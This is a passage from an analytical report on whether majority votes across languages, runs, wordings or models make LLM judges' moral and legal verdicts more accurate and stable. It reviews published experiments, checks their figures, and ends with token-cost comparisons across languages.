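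This pattern would also fit the reported agreement between languages. If the two verdicts were equally common, Fleiss' kappa would be about 0.38, close to the measured 0.40. A general habit of accepting every answer would instead give a kappa near zero. The numbers are therefore possible, but it's odd that most languages would be wrong on slightly more than half of the questions if the model can do the task at all.

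Ties may be part of the explanation. SEMJ used four languages at a time, and if the vote did too, it would often have split two to two. The paper gives no rule for breaking ties. Four independent voters who are each right 58.6% of the time tie on about 35% of questions. The vote is then right 63% of the time if ties are broken at random, but only 45% of the time if every tie counts as a mistake. However, counting ties as mistakes should also have hurt the vote on XStoryCloze, where it did slightly better than the base judge.

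The paper's Wino-X figure of 50.44% may be a mistake. With one verdict on each of 84 items, a vote can score 50.00% or 51.19% but nothing in between, and averaging over five runs doesn't give 50.44% either. On Wino-X-Mt, which has 113 items, 57 correct verdicts give 50.44%. Unless the researchers left out some items, the figure may belong to Wino-X-Mt, and the collapse on Wino-X may not have happened.

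Poor translation may also explain why the vote did worse on XCOPA. The judge translated the questions itself, and XCOPA's languages include Quechua and Haitian Creole, which a model of this size probably handles badly. But XStoryCloze includes Burmese and Basque, and accuracy did not fall there.

Shared errors would explain why even the successful votes gained so little. Suppose each of K voters is wrong with probability ε, and the average correlation between their errors is ρ. The variance of the share of wrong votes, which measures how much that share swings from question to question, is

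ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

If the errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), eleven voters reduce the variance to an eleventh of a single voter's. If ρ is 0.5, they reduce it only to 55%, and if ρ is 1, they don't reduce it at all. *SLMJury* (2026) applies this formula to panels of three different models that graded answers. The best of ten panels scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single model, because the strongest models made mostly the same mistakes. One model's verdicts in different languages may well share even more mistakes.

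The evidence against voting on two-option questions is therefore weaker than it looks in the table, because it rests mainly on one unexplained result from a small model. But these experiments don't provide good evidence for voting either. The single-language vote didn't help much, staying within about a point of the base judge on all six sets.

### Feeding the disagreements back

SEMJ treats a disagreement between languages as a reason to think again. It works as follows:

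1. The model translates the question and the proposed answer into other languages.
2. It judges each version separately and gives a reason.
3. A program calculates the share of language pairs with the same verdict. If the share reaches 80%, the process stops. With four languages, this requires a unanimous verdict, because a single dissent lowers the share to 50%.
4. Otherwise, the model judges again, with all the earlier verdicts and reasons in its prompt. It does this for up to three rounds.

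SEMJ had the highest accuracy on all six test sets, though it beat the majority vote by only 0.2 points on Belebele. It gained 4.7 points over the base judge on XCOPA and 6.0 on Wino-X. Reconsidering in only one language gained 2.1 points on XCOPA and 1.8 on Wino-X, so part of SEMJ's gain came from reconsidering itself. The rest may come from using reasons written in other languages.

Stronger models also became more accurate. On XCOPA, GPT-4.1 improved from 82.8% to 85.4% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 85.5% to 88.6%. The researchers don't report a multilingual vote for these models, so it's unclear whether one would have done as well.

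Disagreement was a reasonable guide to which judgments needed another look. When at least three quarters of the language pairs agreed, the model changed 5.7% of its judgments in the next round, and about half of the changes were corrections. When between half and three quarters agreed, it changed 18.1%, and about two thirds of the changes were corrections. (This assumes that both published rates are shares of all the judgments in each group. With two options, a change that isn't a correction is a new mistake.)

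Accuracy peaked after the third round, but agreement between languages kept rising through the fifth. After the third round, answers in different languages matched more often when they were wrong. The researchers think the model was starting to suppress useful disagreement.

One example shows that a verdict can improve without the model understanding the question. The premise is that a horse stumbled, and the proposed cause is that a fly bit it. In Turkish, the model rejected this cause because a fly bite was not an effect of the horse "kicking". It had apparently misread the verb, and it had confused cause with effect. In Indonesian, it accepted the cause because the pain of a bite could make a horse stumble. After seeing the other verdicts, the model corrected its Turkish verdict, but its new reason was that a bite could make a horse suddenly kick.

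Letting the model read its reasons from other languages could be useful for moral questions, where one version of a question may bring out a consideration that the others miss. But once the model has read its English reasons, its Hindi verdict is no longer independent evidence. If the English reasons are more detailed or more confident, the verdicts in other languages may just follow the English one.

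### A vote on legal questions

The closest legal evidence comes from COLIEE, an annual competition in processing legal texts. Alshehri, Bencomo and Atapour-Abarghouei (2026), in *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing*, describe their entries for the 2026 edition. They took votes across models that all worked in Japanese, rather than across languages. In one task, the program gets a statement from the Japanese bar examination and the relevant articles of the Civil Code, and decides whether the statement follows from them. The organisers supply the correct yes-or-no answer to each question.

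The team built nine voters from six models in the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen families. Some models were used more than once with different instructions, and Qwen3-235B had three votes. A simple majority vote answered 77 of the 82 questions correctly (93.9%). Two systems with more elaborate voting schemes each got 79 right (96.3%) and shared first place. One replaced two of the nine votes with the conclusions of three models that re-examined close questions. The other took the majority of three smaller ensembles. The best rival team got 78 right.

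To estimate how much voting contributed, the researchers used 258 questions from earlier examinations. The best single voter scored 84.9% and the nine-way vote scored 91.9%. This seven-point gain is probably inflated, because the researchers chose the nine voters by searching for the combination that scored highest on those same questions. It is still the best evidence that voting can help with two-option legal questions.

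The gain came largely from using different models. When Llama-3.3-70B voted with three different sets of instructions, the best result was 87.2%. Models from different families disagreed on 17.5% of questions, compared with 11.4% for models from the same family. In a multilingual vote, a single model gives all the verdicts, so it is more like the Llama-3.3 vote than the nine-way vote.

Even the nine voters were far from independent. On average, each was right on about 83% of the earlier questions. If they had been independent, their majority would have been right 99% of the time, but it was right only 92% of the time. On the competition questions, all nine gave the same wrong answer to a statement that depended on the difference between "all" and "any". In two other cases, most of them treated an exception starting with "provided that" as cancelling the main rule. Asking in more languages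 might help with such mistakes if another language makes the distinction clearer, but a faithful translation could just as easily preserve the difficulty.

The vote did worse in a related task, where the system had to find the relevant articles itself and also retrieved some irrelevant ones. Alshehri and colleagues tested the nine-way vote on these articles after the competition, when the correct answers were public. It got 71 of 82 questions right (86.6%), while Qwen3-235B alone, instructed to reason through the issue, the rule and its application, got 75 right (91.5%). The difference is only four questions. They attribute it to the irrelevant articles confusing the weaker models, which then outvoted the strongest one.

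Irrelevant details in a question could make voting across languages less accurate. For example, a tenant who asks about a deposit may add a long account of legally irrelevant quarrels with the landlord. If the model can ignore those details in English but not in Hindi or Swahili, its answers in the weaker languages add votes against the better verdict. Short, clean test questions wouldn't reveal this problem, so an operator should test the vote on questions as long and untidy as the ones users send.

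## Effects on stability

A model may change its verdict on the same case when an operator runs it again, when a user words the question differently, or when the user asks in another language. A multilingual vote reduces changes between runs if the model clearly leans one way. It can reduce or increase changes between wordings. It removes most of the differences between users of different languages because everyone gets the result of the same set of queries.

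Run-to-run changes and wording effects are easy to confuse. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that choose between answers A and B, and each chooses A half the time. One chooses at random however the instructions are worded. The other always chooses A with half of the wordings and always chooses B with the rest. If an operator tests only one wording, the second model looks perfectly stable. Telling the two apart takes several runs of several wordings.

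### Repeated runs

Suppose a model answers "wrong" with probability 0.7 each time, and the answers are independent. Two single answers differ with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. If each run instead collects five answers and returns the majority, the result is "wrong" with probability

10(0.7)³(0.3)² + 5(0.7)⁴(0.3) + (0.7)⁵ ≈ 0.837

Two such runs differ with probability 2 × 0.837 × 0.163, or about 27%. The table gives this rate for other probabilities.

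| Chance of the more common verdict | One answer per run | Five votes per run | Eleven votes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 48% | 43% | 37% |
| 70% | 42% | 27% | 14% |
| 80% | 32% | 11% | 2% |
| 90% | 18% | 2% | under 1% |

If a model is equally likely to give either verdict, voting doesn't make its answer more stable, because the majority of five answers is also equally likely to be either one. The improvement is also small if the model gives one verdict 60% of the time, so voting helps least on the closest questions. Voting makes the model give the verdict it leans towards more consistently, even if that verdict is incorrect.

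The arithmetic is also the same whether the five answers come from five languages or from five samples in one language. An operator who only wants consistent verdicts across runs can use a single-language vote and skip the translation.

In practice, the model's lean will vary from language to language, which can increase or reduce the vote's stability. If it always answers "wrong" in three of five languages, the vote never changes, however erratic the other two are. But suppose it always answers "wrong" in English, always answers "not wrong" in Spanish, and is evenly split in Swahili. The Swahili answer then decides every vote, so two runs differ half the time, whereas asking in English alone would give the same verdict every time.

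*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) measured how often a model's verdict changes when it is given the same hard legal case repeatedly. The study used 500 decisions of US federal appeals courts in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 model summarized each case in three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side, and changed the names to make the case harder to recognize. Three other models then chose the party that should win, each answering every question 20 times with its temperature (the setting for randomness in word choice) at zero.

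Of the models tested, all now old, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave both verdicts on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. In a smaller test, o1 gave both verdicts on 14 of 50 questions, but its temperature was fixed at 1.

These percentages count a question as unstable if even one of the 20 answers differs. A model with a 1% chance of departing from its usual verdict on each answer would be unstable on 18% of questions by this measure. Many of the unstable questions for GPT-4o and Gemini had few dissenting answers, and voting would work well on those. If 19 of 20 answers agree, a five-way vote reduces the chance that two runs differ from 9.5% to about 0.2%. If 14 of 20 agree, the chance falls from 42% to 27%, as in the example above.

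A legal expert who read pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound analysis. The models' answers gave the same arguments different weight from one run to the next. In a commercial speech case, for instance, answers from the same model differed on whether a restriction went further than necessary. A vote on such a question selects the weighing that the model produces more often, which isn't necessarily the better one.

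Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also found that stability indicated little about accuracy. Claude was far more stable than GPT-4o, but it agreed with the courts 52.9% of the time, compared with 53.9% for GPT-4o. The judges had split on every case, so a high score would be surprising. Instability wasn't a reliable sign of an especially hard case either, since only 24 of the 500 questions were unstable for all three models.

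Newer models can be much steadier on moral questions. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) repeated identical prompts days or weeks apart and found that Claude Haiku gave the same answer 97.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 98.8%. A third model, Luna, gave the same answer only 85.6% of the time at a temperature of 1, but its changes largely cancelled out, so its average judgment across stories barely moved.

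If Luna were equally consistent on every question, 85.6% agreement between runs would mean that it gave its usual verdict about 92% of the time, and two five-way votes would differ less than 1% of the time. However, its verdicts probably change mostly on close questions, where voting helps less.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found this kind of concentration when GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared pairs of answers to 29 questions. Each model ran every comparison 50 times. A single run matched the majority of the 50 in 86.6% of cases. A majority vote over three runs matched it about 90% of the time, and a vote over eleven about 95%. On the 14 easier questions, three runs were enough to reach 95%. On the 15 harder ones, it took 15 runs to reach 90% and more than 50 to reach 95%. Only two of the questions were about ethics, too few to show whether judgments on moral questions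 are less stable than others.

Lowering the temperature is a cheaper remedy to try first. At zero, the share of choices that departed from the majority fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. (Yagubyan randomized the order of the two answers, so some of these changes may come from the order instead of chance.)

### Rewordings

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) is the largest test of rewording on moral questions. It uses 2,939 English posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in eleven ways that were meant to preserve the moral conflict. Four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) then judged the posts. They could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information.

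The researchers measured the effect of the rewriting by comparing each new verdict with the model's most common verdict in three runs of the original post. They also changed the instructions for a smaller set of posts. The table shows how often the verdict changed, averaged over the four models.

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Adding, removing or altering a minor detail | 7.5% |
| Adding a persuasive remark, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
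| Changing the point of view or dropping the forum's jargon | 24.3% |
| Asking for an explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the instructions to the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the model's task | 22.5% |
| Giving the post without any instructions | 55.0% |

Minor edits probably had a small effect of their own. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute most of the changes after these edits to chance, because models gave inconsistent verdicts on 8.3% of the original posts. But that figure counts any disagreement among three runs, while the 7.5% for edited posts counts only cases where one new verdict differed from the most common of three. With two possible verdicts, chance alone would produce a third to two thirds as many changes by the second measure, or roughly 3 to 6%.

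The changes to the instructions may have had less effect on typical posts than the table suggests. The smaller set had equal numbers of posts in each of the four fault categories. In the full set, most verdicts blamed the other party, and those verdicts were the most stable. Without instructions, the models wrote free-form advice, and another model had to infer a verdict from it. Two people who classified a sample of this advice agreed with each other only 66% of the time.

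A small change in wording can reverse a verdict. In one post, the narrator had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, because caffeine had often made her anxious. Most of the models initially found nobody at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four models blamed him. The events were the same, although a person might also judge someone more harshly for being so sure of himself.

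Models' legal interpretations can also change with how a question is posed. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) had 15 models label 138 scenarios as "covered" or "not covered", using nine versions of the question. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, the model gave both verdicts at least once. This result doesn't show how often two ordinary wordings would produce different verdicts, because a single version that regularly reversed the answer would be enough to produce it, and some versions added a negation or swapped the order of the options.

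### How voting can amplify a change of wording

A user's wording carries into every language in the set, because all the translations come from the same source text. If the user tells the story in the third person, faithful translations into Spanish, Hindi and Swahili will too. The majority answer can still stay the same if the wording changes the answer in only a few languages. For example, if the answers split six to one and the new wording flips two from the larger side, the original majority still holds, four to three.

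If a change in wording shifts the answers in all languages in the same direction, voting can make the result less stable. Suppose the chance of the answer "wrong" is 0.6 in every language with one wording and 0.4 with another. Two single answers, one for each wording, differ 52% of the time. With five votes per wording, the chance of a "wrong" majority is 68% for the first and 32% for the second, so the two results differ 57% of the time. With hundreds of votes, they would almost always differ. If the chances are 0.9 and 0.7 instead, "wrong" is the more likely answer with both wordings, and five votes reduce the disagreement from 34% to 17%.

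Feng and colleagues observed a similar trade-off when they had Qwen3.6-27B compare pairs of answers using 48 versions of the instructions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the chance that two identical requests gave different answers from 35% to under 1%, but it raised the contribution of the wording to overall disagreement from 1.1 to 5.4 percentage points. At temperature 0, a slight preference under one wording became a nearly fixed answer, so wordings that produced slight but opposite preferences now almost always produced opposite answers. The increase also appeared with new questions and new instructions, and to a lesser extent in a Gemma model.

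Wording affected the answers more than before, but the share of matching answers across wordings still rose from 57% to 71% because the drop in randomness had a larger effect. An operator who looked only at that percentage might wrongly conclude that wording mattered less.

Lowering the temperature also produced more ties in votes that gave each order of the two answers equal weight. A model that always picks the first option is perfectly repeatable, but its answers to four requests, two in each order, will always split two to two. Breaking ties with a coin toss instead of withholding an answer changed the estimated effect of lower temperature on accuracy by 9.84 percentage points.

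Reducing the effect of wording requires votes from different wordings as well as different languages. Varying the wording averages out accidental choices of phrase, but it may not remove a slant in the user's account. In Yagubyan's test, a second set of instructions changed the majority choice in five of 20 cases, even though each majority came from 20 answers. Some of those changes could be due to chance, because a vote over 20 answers is unreliable on close questions.

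An operator could also rewrite every question in a standard form before translating it. Two users who describe the same events differently would then be more likely to get the same verdict. However, the standard form introduces its own bias. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the point of view, the models shifted towards blaming everyone or no one. When they changed the instructions, 1,715 verdicts went from blaming the narrator to clearing them, while 395 went the other way. Adding more languages would not correct a shift in one direction if the form and instructions stayed the same.

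Repeated runs can help identify the questions where wording and language are likely to matter. The less consistent a model was across runs on an original post, the more likely it was to change its verdict after a rewrite. From their English and Chinese experiments, Li and colleagues estimate that about half of the unstable verdicts were sensitive to both the language of the question and the language of the reasoning, though they inferred this from overall rates of change and did not track individual dilemmas.

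### The asker's language

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* measures how much the asker's language affects models' answers to policy questions. Joel Barmettler asked leading models about 48 Swiss referendums from 2021 to 2026 in German, French, Italian and Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. He didn't need machine translation because the government had published information booklets in all four languages. The models read a short summary from the booklet and had to answer yes or no, at a temperature of zero. He left Gemini 3.1 Pro out of the comparison because it refused 98% of the questions in German.

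| Model | Same answer in all four languages | Lowest and highest share of "yes" in any language |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 46–48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8% | 46–50% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83.3% | 45–52% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.3% | 6–17% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.2% | 54–60% |
| Command A | 77.1% | 40–54% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | 54–94% |
| Mistral Large | 50.0% | 17–82% |

GPT-5.4 gave different answers across languages on only one referendum, so a multilingual vote would have had almost no inconsistency to correct. Mistral's answers differed on half of the referendums. It answered "yes" 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh, but it also refused 42% of the Romansh questions. The comparison ignores refusals, so some of Mistral's matching answers come from fewer than four languages.

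Grok nearly always answered "no", which makes its 83.3% consistency less impressive. Its answers would have matched in all four languages about 61% of the time even if they had been independent. For DeepSeek, which answered "yes" slightly more than half the time, that figure is 14%. GPT-5.4's consistency may also be partly due to memorized referendum results, since many were public before the model's release. Barmettler found no significant difference in how often models matched the outcomes of earlier and later referendums, but he had few later ones to test.

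The models' French and German answers did not diverge more where French-speaking and German-speaking cantons voted further apart. Including French answers in a majority vote would therefore not have been a reliable way to represent French speakers' views.

With a fixed language set, the asker's language matters much less, because a question asked in German and one asked in French both go to the model in the same languages, under the same counting rule. The remaining differences come from the translations and from chance. If the model answers "wrong" 70% of the time in each of five languages, two users can still get different verdicts 27% of the time, even with identical translations. Reusing the first verdict would prevent this, but only if the program can identify that both users are asking about the same case.

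Getting the same verdict in every language is not evidence that the verdict is correct, since any fixed procedure would produce this uniformity. For example, tossing a coin once for each question and reusing the result would give German and French speakers the same answer. The SEMJ experiments also showed that agreement between languages can keep rising after accuracy has peaked.

A vote can also spread an error to people who would otherwise have received the right answer. Suppose a model is right about a tenant's deposit in English, Spanish and French but wrong in Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Swahili. The vote gives everyone the wrong answer, including people who ask in the first three languages. If 80% of users write in those languages, the share who get the right answer falls from 80% to zero.

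Majority voting across languages would not remove a bias that a model has in all of them. Grok, for example, answered "no" to at least 83% of the referendums in every language, and in German it rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. A multilingual vote would give Swiss users more uniform answers, but most of them would still be "no".

### A vote among models

Voting among several models within each language is a different way to improve consistency. Fu and Liu tested this in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* with models that graded answers, using five datasets with matching versions in several languages. The datasets covered reading, mathematics, translation, dialogue and summaries. Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and Aya-Expanse-32B each judged whether an answer was correct, and the majority judgment became the verdict for that language. The table gives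 Fleiss' kappa between languages for these yes-or-no judgments.

| Task | Least consistent model | Most consistent model | Vote among the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Mathematics | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Translation | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Dialogue | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Summaries | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

The vote was more consistent than the least consistent model on every task except translation. Fu and Liu emphasize this comparison because an operator may not know in advance which model is the least reliable. But the vote beat the most consistent model only on dialogue and summaries, and it never did so when the models graded answers from 1 to 5 instead.

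These kappas are also a poor measure of accuracy. Every answer the models graded was a reference answer, so the right judgment was always "correct". GPT-3.5, which was not part of the vote, approved 97.7% of the answers in the reading task but had a kappa of only 0.14, because kappa discounts agreement expected by chance.

A vote among models produces a separate verdict in each language, so a Thai speaker and a German speaker can still get different results. This vote can correct one model's mistake in Thai if the other two models handle Thai well. A vote among languages combines one model's verdicts into a single result for everyone, which leaves no separate verdicts to compare. Fu and Liu's improvement in kappa is therefore not evidence that voting among languages would make a model's judgments more reliable.

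## How many languages, which ones, and what they cost

Each language in a vote adds a translation and at least one more request to the model. In experiments that varied the number of languages, most of the benefit came from the first few languages. These experiments used mathematics, science questions and answer-grading, and many of the differences come from only a few questions.

### How many languages

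The researchers behind *When Languages Disagree* varied the number of languages in SEMJ, their method of having the model reconsider when its verdicts conflict. The figures therefore measure repeated reconsideration, not a plain vote. They published these gains in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Languages | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | +0.32 | +1.44 | +2.30 | +0.58 | +0.24 | +0.12 |

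They describe each figure as the gain over the previous setting, which would make the step to four languages the largest. But SEMJ's accuracy on the causal-reasoning test XCOPA was 61.06% with two languages and 63.36% with four, a difference of exactly 2.30 points. The 2.30 may therefore be the gain from two languages to four. If so, and if the third language added 1.44, the fourth added only 0.86.

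On either reading, using more than five languages helps little. Going from eight to ten adds 0.12 points but requires a quarter more judgments. XCOPA has 200 test questions in each of 11 languages, so 0.12 points is about three judgments out of 2,200.

Yu and colleagues measured a plain vote on MGSM's 250 mathematics problems. They tried every combination of their eleven languages and reported the most accurate one of each size. The middle column, which is not in their paper, shows the number of possible combinations of each size.

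| Languages in the set | Possible sets | Accuracy of the best set |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55 | 90.80% |
| 3 | 165 | 91.35% |
| 4 | 330 | 91.87% |
| 5 | 462 | 92.03% |
| 6 | 462 | 92.09% |
| 7 | 330 | 92.08% |
| 8 | 165 | 91.94% |
| 9 | 55 | 91.90% |
| 10 | 11 | 91.50% |
| 11 | 1 | 91.26% |

They conclude that beyond six languages, the additional ones start to outvote correct answers. That may be right, but the best of 462 sets benefits more from luck than the best of 55, and the only set of eleven doesn't benefit at all. Accuracy rises and falls roughly with the number of sets, so picking the best set at each size could by itself produce much of this curve. The highest and lowest accuracies differ by only 1.29 points, or about three problems.

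Their other evidence that some languages harm the vote is weaker. As they added answers to the vote one at a time, accuracy peaked at 92.0% after 24 answers and then stayed between 90.4% and 91.6% up to the 110th. But the first 11 answers already covered all 11 languages, and the later ones were repeat samples in the same languages, so new languages can't have caused the drop.

Gao and colleagues similarly found that Qwen2.5-72B's best multilingual vote on difficult science questions became less accurate as the number of languages grew.

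Shared errors would make the benefit of adding languages level off even if no language made the vote less accurate. With an average correlation of 0.4 between errors, three languages reduce the vote's variance only as much as 1.7 independent voters would, five as much as 1.9, and eleven as much as 2.2. Adding more languages could never reduce it more than 2.5 independent voters would.

### Which languages

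The SEMJ experiments also compared ways of choosing the four languages.

| Choice of languages | Accuracy | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.36% | 0.447 |
| High-resource | 61.95% | 0.439 |
| Low-resource | 63.15% | 0.434 |
| Same language family | 61.97% | 0.448 |
| Different families | 62.06% | 0.458 |

The researchers averaged five runs but give no margins of error. As a rough estimate, if switching from one set to another changed 10% of the judgments, and all 2,200 judgments were independent, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a chance difference) would be √(0.10 / 2200), or about 0.7 points. But the judgments concern the same 200 questions, and if the judgments on each question change together, the standard error would be closer to 2.2 points.

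The gap of 1.41 points between random and high-resource languages is therefore at most about two standard errors, and may be well within the noise. The gap of 0.21 points between random and low-resource languages is too small to be meaningful. A set of four languages also cannot be purely high-resource or purely low-resource, because the researchers class only two of XCOPA's languages as high-resource (Italian and Chinese) and three as low-resource.

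Languages from different families did no better than languages from the same one, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that diverse perspectives matter more than a carefully designed set of languages. The results do suggest that an operator shouldn't choose high-resource languages automatically.

The mathematics results show the same pattern. Russian is in all ten of Yu and colleagues' best sets. Swahili is in the best sets of three and four languages, although a vote among Swahili answers alone scored only 80.0%, compared with 82.4% for French and German. French doesn't appear until the set of ten. Telugu, the weakest language, appears only in the set of eleven, which includes every language.

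A set of languages that suits one model may not suit another. Gao and colleagues looked for languages in which a model did well both on questions it got right in most languages and on questions it got right in only a few. For the science questions, these included Japanese and Hungarian for Qwen2.5-72B, and Spanish and Vietnamese for a Llama model trained to reason at length. French was the only language common to all three models they tested.

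A vote over the four languages with the highest oracle accuracy scored 1.0 to 2.5 points higher than a vote over four random ones, depending on the model. The researchers chose those four using the same questions, so an operator would probably see a smaller improvement on new questions.

Asking a question in different languages doesn't guarantee different reasoning. *Language Matters* (2025) found that models that write long reasoning before answering did most of it in English or Chinese, whatever the language of the question, and then answered in the user's language. Their reasoning and answers were in different languages in more than 90% of the cases analysed. A vote across Spanish, Korean and Swahili may therefore count three verdicts that the model reached in English.

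### Accuracy by language on moral questions

An operator choosing languages for moral questions needs to know how accurate the model is in each one. *Moral Reasoning Across Languages* provides such figures for English, Chinese, Russian, Vietnamese and Indonesian. Its Multilingual Moral Reasoning Benchmark has 2,170 scenarios in three sets:

- single sentences with two possible labels, from the ETHICS collection
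- paragraphs, which add context and less obvious moral cues, with text written by models such as ChatGPT
- long dilemmas with three possible answers, which state the moral principles to apply

The researchers translated the scenarios with a DeepSeek model. Bilingual annotators checked the results, with Google Translate as a second comparison. The researchers removed scenarios with conflicting or ambiguous moral content, so the benchmark leaves out many of the close cases where a vote could change the verdict.

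The five models, all now old, answered with randomness in word choice turned off. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy on sentences, paragraphs and long dilemmas.

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-8B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96.5 / 84.8 / 91.1 | 86.5 / 72.0 / 78.5 | 92.9 / 75.7 / 87.4 | 88.3 / 72.1 / 84.0 | 90.8 / 79.6 / 63.7 |
| Chinese | 88.1 / 81.8 / 90.6 | 78.4 / 65.9 / 53.4 | 84.3 / 72.5 / 77.7 | 79.7 / 69.0 / 63.4 | 81.2 / 71.9 / 66.4 |
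| Russian | 91.7 / 82.9 / 91.3 | 75.3 / 64.5 / 55.4 | 84.9 / 74.7 / 86.4 | 76.2 / 64.6 / 78.0 | 84.2 / 74.5 / 47.3 |
| Vietnamese | 86.7 / 80.6 / 85.6 | 67.3 / 66.3 / 49.0 | 77.1 / 71.5 / 80.7 | 65.2 / 58.2 / 72.6 | 73.4 / 68.7 / 27.6 |
| Indonesian | 90.3 / 82.9 / 82.0 | 75.6 / 68.9 / 50.1 | 79.2 / 67.1 / 75.5 | 63.0 / 57.1 / 70.2 | 72.5 / 71.1 / 44.0 |

English scored highest in 13 of the 15 comparisons. The ranking of the other languages varied by model and by set. On the paragraphs, the gap between the best and worst languages was 4.2 points for GPT-4 and 15 points for Llama-3-8B. Mixtral scored 27.6% on long dilemmas in Vietnamese, which is worse than guessing at random among three answers.

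The researchers tested the differences between languages, and most were not statistically significant. They take this as a sign of inconsistent moral reasoning, but it only means that chance could explain those differences.

The paper's main claim about low-resource languages concerns training, not voting. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on moral questions in one language, first with correct labels and then with corrupted ones, and tested it in the others. They conclude that training in Indonesian or Vietnamese has the strongest effect on performance in the other languages, improving it when the labels are correct and harming it when they are corrupted.

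Their published scores only partly support this. On single sentences, training on correct Russian labels raised accuracy in the other four languages by an average of 8.9 points, compared with 6.8 for Indonesian and 6.3 for Vietnamese. (The researchers report a higher figure for Indonesian because they calculated one of the gains from a lower starting score than the one in the table above.) Corrupted Vietnamese labels also did the least damage to other languages on single sentences, not the most. Indonesian and Vietnamese did come first on paragraphs, but the paragraph results for training in English and in Russian are almost identical in all five languages, which suggests a copying mistake.

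The claim is about how training in one language affects the others, so even if it is right, a Vietnamese verdict could still be a poor vote.

### A reliable voter or a different one

Adding a language to the vote is useful if the model is accurate in that language and makes different mistakes in it than in the languages already included. These conditions often conflict, because in the languages where the model is most accurate, it may make mostly the same mistakes as in English.

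For a vote among three languages on a two-option question, let p₀ be the accuracy in English, and p₁ and p₂ the accuracies in the other two. If the errors are independent, the vote beats English alone when

p₁/(1 − p₁) × p₂/(1 − p₂) > p₀/(1 − p₀)

Adding two languages to the vote improves on English alone only if their odds of being right, multiplied together, exceed the odds in English. If English is 90% accurate, its odds are 9 to 1. If the two added languages are as accurate as each other, each needs odds of more than 3 to 1, or an accuracy above 75%.

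If the errors were independent across languages, adding Chinese and Russian to English would raise Llama-3-8B's accuracy on single moral sentences from 88.3% to 91.1%. Adding Vietnamese and Indonesian instead would lower it to 81.7%.

An accurate language can add almost nothing to a vote if its errors overlap with those of the other languages. Suppose English is 90% accurate and each of two other languages is right on 97% of the questions that English gets right but only 7% of those it gets wrong. Both are 88% accurate, but if they are otherwise independent, a vote among the three is still about 90% accurate. Two languages with only 80% accuracy but independent errors would raise the vote's accuracy to 92.8%. At 70% accuracy, they would lower it to 86.8%. An operator should therefore look for languages whose errors differ from those in English but whose accuracy is still above the threshold.

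### Counting the calls

For N languages including the source, a simple vote takes N − 1 calls for translations and N for verdicts. Having a model count the verdicts, rather than a program, adds one call. Five languages therefore take nine calls, or ten if a model counts the verdicts. With the four-request protocol for collecting verdicts, five languages take 4 translations and 20 verdicts.

Translating and answering in the same request reduces the number of calls. Diskind and colleagues did this by having the model translate the question, answer it and translate the answer back. They still had to limit their experiment because of cost. Answering about 18,000 questions on general facts in 13 languages required roughly 234,000 separate lines of reasoning.

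SEMJ needs more computation on hard questions because each further round repeats the judgment in all four languages. A question that never settles takes at least twelve judgments. SEMJ's designers suggest training a model on the improved judgments to avoid this extra computation later, but the method would then lose the advantage of needing no retraining.

### Tokens and prices

The number of calls is only a rough guide to cost, because providers charge by the token. A token is a short piece of text, often a whole word in English but only part of one in other languages. Diskind and colleagues therefore measured cost as the total number of tokens the model reads and writes across all languages and the final step that combines the answers.

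The same content takes more tokens in most languages than in English. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, compared token counts for 1,997 English news sentences and their professional translations, using tokenizers from several model families. The figures are ratios of each language's token count to the English count.

| Language | OpenAI | Qwen3 | DeepSeek | Gemma 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
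| Spanish | 1.26 | 1.45 | 1.43 | 1.23 | 1.26 |
| French | 1.36 | 1.56 | 1.55 | 1.41 | 1.31 |
| Chinese | 1.26 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.40 |
| Arabic | 1.43 | 1.66 | 1.70 | 1.52 | 1.30 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 4.56 | 2.90 | 1.34 | 1.84 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 6.27 | 6.46 | 2.43 | 14.32 |

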